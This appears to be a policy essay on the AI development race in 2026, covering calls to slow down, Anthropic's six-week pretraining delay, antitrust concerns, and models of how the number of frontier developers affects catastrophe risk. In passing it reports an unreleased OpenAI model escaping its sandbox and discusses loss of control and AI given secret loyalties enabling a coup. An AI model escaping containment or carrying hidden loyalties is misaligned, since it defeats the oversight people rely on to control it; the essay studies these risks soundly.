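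Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company trying to lead by example also speeds up the race it wants to make safer. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, but says the leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards. He adds that the example still works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to race for first place, and considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. He also has a smaller doubt about the recruiting story, because candidates who want to seem a good fit at Anthropic may praise its safety practices whether or not they care about them.

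### Calls for everyone to slow down

In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that one developer could pause immediately but would accomplish much less than a group, because "it would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public deliberation they wanted. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too and each could verify that the rest had stopped. The developers would have to come from several countries and agree on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would judge.

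OpenAI took a different view in a report published the same week. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes it as saying that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". OpenAI wanted democratic governments to set the rules. Each company thus gave a reason not to be the first to slow down, and both could keep their word even if neither ever did.

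Scientific American interviewed the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa for *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. He doubted that Anthropic's call to slow down was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

Anthropic claims that a lone pause mainly changes who leads. This fits Armstrong's model, in which only the winner can cause a catastrophe, better than Gan's, in which each developer's research is itself dangerous. Amodei's account of recent accidents in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is closer to Gan's model. He says that incidents similar to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A pause at Anthropic would at least have reduced the chance of another incident there.

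A reader's comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) makes the case for staying in the race. If AI has an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly, and 60 percent when anyone else does, stopping alone looks like a mistake. With one equally fast rival, staying in the race lowers the risk of a bad outcome from 40 to 30 percent. With three, the risk falls only to 35 percent, so the benefit of a careful developer competing also shrinks as the field grows.

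This calculation assumes that only the winning developer can cause a catastrophe. If each developer could cause one independently, with the same chances of failure, the risk with one rival would be 40 percent if Anthropic left and 52 percent if it stayed. A company can therefore be more careful than its rivals and still increase the risk of catastrophe by competing with them.

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,100 employees of AI developers signed it, rather than the companies themselves. A company could stop on its own, but it would bear all the losses while its rivals carried on, so it is consistent to ask for a common rule while declining to go first. Asking is also convenient, since it requires no sacrifice until a government grants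 the request.

The next month, OpenAI slowed down without waiting for a rule. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources into safety work after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The accident gave OpenAI a private reason to stop that its rivals lacked, because it needed to know that its own systems were under control.

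In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down and proposed three steps.

1. Developers give outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

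Anthropic made its own restraint visible by allowing evaluators inside the company, but left limits on speed for developers to adopt together. This fits the race models, in which a developer puts itself at a disadvantage by slowing down alone, while better monitoring makes it easier for others to follow. But evaluators inside one developer give the others proof only about that developer.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the proposal. He said that shifting attention to safety would have drawbacks but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American developers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, also responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was more suspicious. He agreed that a commercial race was likely to produce the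 worst outcomes, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it proposed to slow everyone down. He didn't think the industry should police itself.

Self-interest could explain why leading and trailing companies both support a common rule. A leader gains if the rule preserves its lead, and a company that is behind gains if the rule slows the leader down. So a chief executive who endorses such a rule may fear a catastrophe, want protection from competition, or both, and the endorsement alone doesn't show which.

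The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also from September, has six signatories. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators across the industry. It therefore extends one developer's promise to several, but it covers audits and not speed, so Gan doubts that it will slow the race. Developers have yet to reach the harder agreement, on speed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took his employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that the company will find it difficult to pace AI at all, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on how.

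### Six weeks without pretraining

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had gone further alone. It had delayed pretraining its next generation of models, the first stage of building them, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve their alignment and the security of their weights. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and called the delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

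In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) and his group at the AI Futures Project estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of two to three days later, about a twentieth of the nominal delay, though they thought this was slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

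Slowing down has benefits beyond the two or three days if Anthropic uses the time to fix its security or a model's behaviour. But outsiders can't yet tell whether it has made such fixes, or how much it has slowed down.

Anthropic also agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a much stronger model to help build later ones. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects more from these waits than from the pause in pretraining.

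| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model with very wide ranges. The longer wait assumes a generous rule that covers every small improvement from January 2027. Lifland supports both but thinks they are far from enough, because in his view making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China.

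Within four months, the two leading developers had each slowed some of their training. Anthropic may have been responding to OpenAI's restraint, as Sugden's theory of reciprocity would predict. Amodei's explanation suggests instead that the same events alarmed both companies. He wrote in September that every developer should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had been its own failure, and that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails after Anthropic's announcement, but in doing so OpenAI supported a common rule and did not match Anthropic's delay.

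Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after it went public. A single day's price is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay, since other news could have moved it and the shares were new. The rise could mean that investors value caution, that they thought the delay too small to matter, or that they expected regulation to protect the leading companies. Still, the rise makes it harder to argue that even a short delay would do a listed company serious financial harm, though a six-month delay would be a much tougher test.

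A developer runs little antitrust risk if it slows down without consulting its competitors, but more if they agree to slow down together. In September, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. If a developer persuades its only two or three serious rivals to slow down with it, the danger from AI falls much further than if it slows down alone, but the arrangement looks much more like a cartel.

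## The case for fewer developers and the case for more

A government could try to change the number of developers instead of asking each one to hold back. It could approve mergers, combine the leading companies in one project, or help newcomers enter. *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (Frazier, 2026) relays an allegation that the Biden administration considered keeping the number of frontier firms fairly low. Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, wants more of them. Both sides expect their preferred number to make AI safer.

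### The argument for mergers

1. A catastrophe would ruin every developer, but each counts only its own losses when it decides how careful to be.
2. When two developers merge, the new company counts the losses of both. It also has one fewer rival to watch, and one fewer that could take its customers during a delay.
3. So mergers make developers more careful.

Naudé and Dimitri (2018) hold a version of this view in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*. They think AI becomes harder to control as more teams compete to build it, and they want policies that keep the field small. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) support the point about delay. They argue that a company certain to be first would spend as much on safety as customers, courts and regulators made worthwhile, and that competition can push spending below that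 level. But they recommend cooperation between companies rather than mergers, and think a company with no prospect of future competitors would probably have weaker market reasons to be careful.

Suppose four developers are worth 100 each, and a new safety test would lower the risk of a catastrophe that ruins them all by one percentage point. The test costs 1.5 to develop. A developer acting alone would save only 1 on average, so it would not develop the test, but a merged pair would save 2 and would go ahead. The merger changes the decision because the test costs the same whatever the size of the company. A delay, by contrast, costs a larger company more, so a merger makes delaying more attractive mainly by keeping customers who would otherwise have left one partner for the other.

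Mergers that stop at two developers may also fail to end the race. In Gan's model, going from three developers to two lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 75 to 53 percent. Going from two to one would lower it to about 6 percent, because a developer with no rivals faces the same hurdle as under the common rule. In Polborn's model, the danger is greatest with two developers. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the last merger, which leaves a single developer.

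### A single project

The argument for going all the way is short.

1. Developers cut corners because a rival might get there first.
2. A project that combined all the developers would have no rival.
3. So it could slow down or stop when the danger was greatest.

Naudé and Dimitri propose something close to this, in which a coalition of governments, such as the European Union, would commission AGI through public procurement and write safety constraints into the contract. They acknowledge that this would amount to nationalising AGI. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines a project that combines only Western developers. According to the note, these developers would race each other less, but perhaps not much less, since teams inside the project could still compete and governments could regulate separate companies instead of combining them.

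A Western project would still have Chinese rivals. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen its lead and give it more time to pause later. For example, if pooling saved three months, a seven-month lead would grow to ten. But China might pool its own resources and cut the lead back to seven, or steal the model weights and cut it to almost nothing. Forethought adds that a government could find it politically harder to pause if it had set up the project to beat China.

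The most serious objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. No other Western organisation would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems to outsiders, and closer ties to the government. Forethought thinks this would make a coup more likely, partly because someone could more easily give the AI secret loyalties without being caught. A government could restrict the project's lobbying and let many companies sell versions of its models, but Forethought doubts that such limits would hold once the project was very powerful. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an extreme case, in which AI advances so fast that the first project to build AGI decides what happens next and whether to share power. *AI centralization and the One Ring* argues that having several projects would relieve much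 of this concern.

This objection matters less if people are likely to lose control of AI altogether, since nobody can use an AI to seize power if nobody controls it. Suppose a single project would cut the chance of losing control by a quarter, but would raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 2 to 10 percent if people kept control. If the chance of losing control starts at 20 percent, the project raises the chance of one disaster or the other from 21.6 to 23.5 percent. If it starts at 60 percent, the project lowers that combined chance from 60.8 to 50.5 percent. People who agree on the risk of dictatorship can therefore disagree about the project because they disagree on how likely people are to lose control.

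A single project's mistakes would also be more consequential, because nobody outside it would have a comparable model to help spot them or repair the damage. But it might make fewer mistakes about what to release, since it would avoid the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic developer decides for everyone.

Forethought's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Forethought is very unsure of this, but thinks anyone very confident in the opposite view is mistaken.

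### OpenAI's promise to step aside

A developer could also leave the race voluntarily. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be that the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

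OpenAI's promise would remove a rival when the pressure to hurry was greatest, while leaving the market competitive until then. However, OpenAI would judge for itself whether another project was safety-conscious and close to success. If there were three other leading developers and OpenAI joined one of them, the other two would still be racing.

The promise in OpenAI's charter applies when another project is ahead, while Anthropic's current promise to delay as leader applies only when Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else. When the two companies are level, as they were in late November, neither promise applies.

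It is also unclear whether OpenAI still stands by its promise. Desmarais (2026) points out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the company's new principles don't mention stepping aside, although the charter was still on its website in June 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could lead to a joint pause but does not commit OpenAI to giving up its own project. Altman also promises to resist the concentration of power in a few hands, which OpenAI could cite as a reason not to merge with a rival.

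### The argument from customers

Frazier makes the main economic argument for a larger field.

1. Businesses suffer when an AI model they use fails, so they prefer safer models.
2. With more developers to choose from, they can more easily switch to a safer one.
3. So competition makes developers improve safety.

Frazier suggests, for example, that some companies may be slower to adopt xAI's Grok than certain versions of ChatGPT because Grok seems riskier, though the two are about equally capable. He says the argument requires a variety of models and buyers who understand the risks.

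Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives partial support. In Tsoy's model, one AI developer supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such failures and can pay for extra safety training. They generally spend more on it than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lets an agency take sales from its rivals. The agency's gain from cutting its own costs is larger than the industry's by a factor of

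(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. If γ is 0.8, the factor is 1.7 with two agencies and 3.7 with five.

But when there are more agencies, each has a smaller business to protect. If γ is 0.8 and the cost of accidents is inversely proportional to the amount of safety training, five agencies would each aim for about 20 percent less training than two would. The developer, by contrast, invests more in safety when it has more business customers, because the same work benefits all of them. It may still invest too little, because it can't charge them for the full benefit.

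These results concern competition between the developer's customers, not between developers. Tsoy also sketches a version with several developers, in which competition lowers the fees they charge but leaves safety investment unchanged. The paper therefore supports the claim that buyers reward safety, but not that adding developers would increase safety investment.

Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks. Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against them because, as Askell and colleagues point out, much of the harm would fall on other people. A travel agency may pay for a chatbot that never misleads a customer, but it has little reason to pay for better containment of the developer's unreleased models.

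Frazier concedes that having many frontier developers may make loss of control and theft of model weights more likely. He accepts these risks because he thinks a concentrated industry is certain to stagnate and to gain too much influence over its regulators. The claim about stagnation is doubtful. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) counts only about three frontier companies but describes them as fiercely competitive. It reports that the price of using OpenAI's best model fell eightfold in about eight months of 2025, while its quality improved.

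### Different methods and more critics

Diversity is another possible benefit of a larger field. Any method of building AI may have a hidden flaw, and developers that use different methods are less likely to share it. So a larger field is more likely to contain at least one sound model. Frazier worries that vague regulation would discourage developers from trying new methods, even ones that could turn out safer.

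Suppose each developer's model has an independent 10 percent chance of a dangerous flaw.

| Developers | Chance that every model is flawed | Chance that at least one is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Having more developers helps if one sound model is enough, for example to find weaknesses in the others or defend against them. But if a single flawed model can cause a catastrophe, every additional developer adds to the risk. Shared methods also reduce the benefit of having more developers. If there were a 5 percent chance of a flaw common to all the models, the chance that every model was flawed could never fall below 5 percent, however many developers there were.

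More developers could also mean more critics. Forethought argues that rivals have reasons to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. A safety researcher who objects to an employer's conduct can resign and join a competitor, which gives the employer a reason to listen. If there were only one project, resigning would mean giving up work on frontier models.

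However, if cautious researchers keep moving to cautious companies, fewer people remain at careless ones to object. This makes the least careful developer even less careful, which is especially harmful for weakest-link risks. Critics at other companies also can't see most of a developer's internal work.

### Changing the gap instead of the number

A developer that is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead, however many rivals it has. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examine whether a government could create such a lead by subsidising one developer's computing power.

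In their model, each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the total performance of all developers. Its safety level, s, is the odds that it avoids a disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90 percent chance. Safety depends on the computing power spent on it, X, and on performance, p:

s = A × X^α × p^(−θ)

The parameters A and α measure how productive safety work is, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable model safe. Performance rises with the β-th power of the compute devoted to it.

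If α and β are both ½, doubling both kinds of spending multiplies s by 1.19 when θ is 0.5 and by 0.84 when θ is 1.5. Cheaper computing power for everyone therefore makes AI safer if safety work keeps pace with performance, and more dangerous if it does not.

A very large subsidy for one developer works differently, because the other developers can hardly compete. The favoured one can win easily and use its cheap computing power for safety. Jensen and colleagues find that such a subsidy can bring the chance of disaster as close to zero as desired. They reached this result by solving many numerical examples and did not prove it in general. The result also assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A developer that gained from being faster even without rivals might still hurry.

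A smaller subsidy can backfire, even if it goes to the more careful developer. Jensen and colleagues compare developers that would lose different amounts in a disaster, and find that it is often safer to subsidise the one with less to lose. That developer cuts its safety spending sharply if it falls behind, while the more careful one does not.

For example, suppose a careful developer has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster and a careless one has a 10 percent chance, for a total risk of 11.8 percent. If a subsidy lowers the careful developer's risk to 1 percent but the careless one hurries to catch up and raises its own to 15 percent, the total rises to 15.9 percent. If the careless developer gets the subsidy instead, its risk might fall to 6 percent while the careful one's rises only to 3 percent, for a total of 8.8 percent.

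The advice changes if only the winner can cause a disaster and the developers disagree strongly about how hard safety is. It is then better to subsidise the developer that thinks safety is hard. A government would therefore need to know who can cause the harm, how careful each developer really is and how the others would react. The government might easily favour the developer with the best models or the best political connections instead.

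Even without a subsidy, leading companies can try to slow the developers behind them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information to detect Chinese competitors that copy their models' outputs, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This could give all three more time, but it doesn't extend any one company's lead over the other two.

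### Whether anyone can choose the number

Naudé and Dimitri argue that the difficulty of building AGI will keep the field small whatever governments do. They use an all-pay contest, in which losers don't get back what they spent. A team that invests x wins a prize of 1 with probability

a × x / (b + total investment by all teams)

where a is the team's best possible chance of success and b measures the difficulty of the research. Each team tries to maximise its chance of winning without losing money on average.

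Suppose two teams both have an a of 0.8 and a b of 10, but the first pays 0.01 per unit of investment and the second pays 0.0125. The first invests 70 units, which gives it a 70 percent chance of winning and costs 0.70, so it breaks even. Each unit the second team invested would then bring in at most 0.01 and cost 0.0125, so the second team stays out. In general, only the team with the best combination of technology and costs takes part, unless other teams tie with it.

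If the first team maximises profit instead, it invests only about 13 units, and the second enters and invests 41. A leader determined to win whatever the expense can therefore keep rivals out, while one that wants a good return lets them in. In 2018 Naudé and Dimitri put the number of serious contenders at half a dozen at most, and that estimate still holds for frontier AI. Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026) lists a $122 billion fundraising by OpenAI, which few other organisations could match.

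Developers slightly behind the frontier need far less money than those at the frontier. Goldstein and Salib report that GPT-4, the best language model of 2023, cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a much better model that had cost just over $5 million, not counting earlier research. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that cost $1 billion would cost $125 million two years later. They expect the market to always include such followers, many of them offering open-weight models.

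Governments can therefore influence how many developers compete at the frontier, but they have much less control over how many reach the same capability later. Naudé and Dimitri also propose a tax on the winner that rises with the danger of its AGI. In the example above, a tax of more than 87.5 percent of the prize would keep both teams out of the race, but a tax in one country would not deter a follower in another. Even a single frontier project could delay the misuse of a new capability only until followers reached it, about six months later by Goldstein and Salib's estimate.

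### Lone caution under each structure

The next table compares each structure with a frontier of three evenly matched developers. A developer with more reason to hold back might not do so. If it has no close rivals, its leaders may still underestimate the danger or want the power that AGI would bring, and outsiders may find it harder to stop them.

| Structure | Is lone caution more rational for the developer? | Is it more useful to the world? |
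|---|---|---|
| Two frontier developers after a merger | Somewhat, because it has more to lose in a catastrophe and one fewer rival | Yes if each developer's research is dangerous in itself; no if the least careful developer sets the risk |
| One national project with a close foreign rival | Not much, because it still fears losing the race | Probably, unless the foreign rival speeds up |
| One worldwide project | Yes, because nobody can overtake it | Yes, because no rival can cancel its restraint |
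| Ten evenly matched developers | Only for failures that customers notice | Usually not, though publishing a safety method helps more |
| One developer far ahead of the rest | Yes, while the lead lasts | Yes, until the others catch up |
| Three developers with open-weight followers close behind | No, because customers can switch to a free model | No for misuse; still useful against accidents with its own models |
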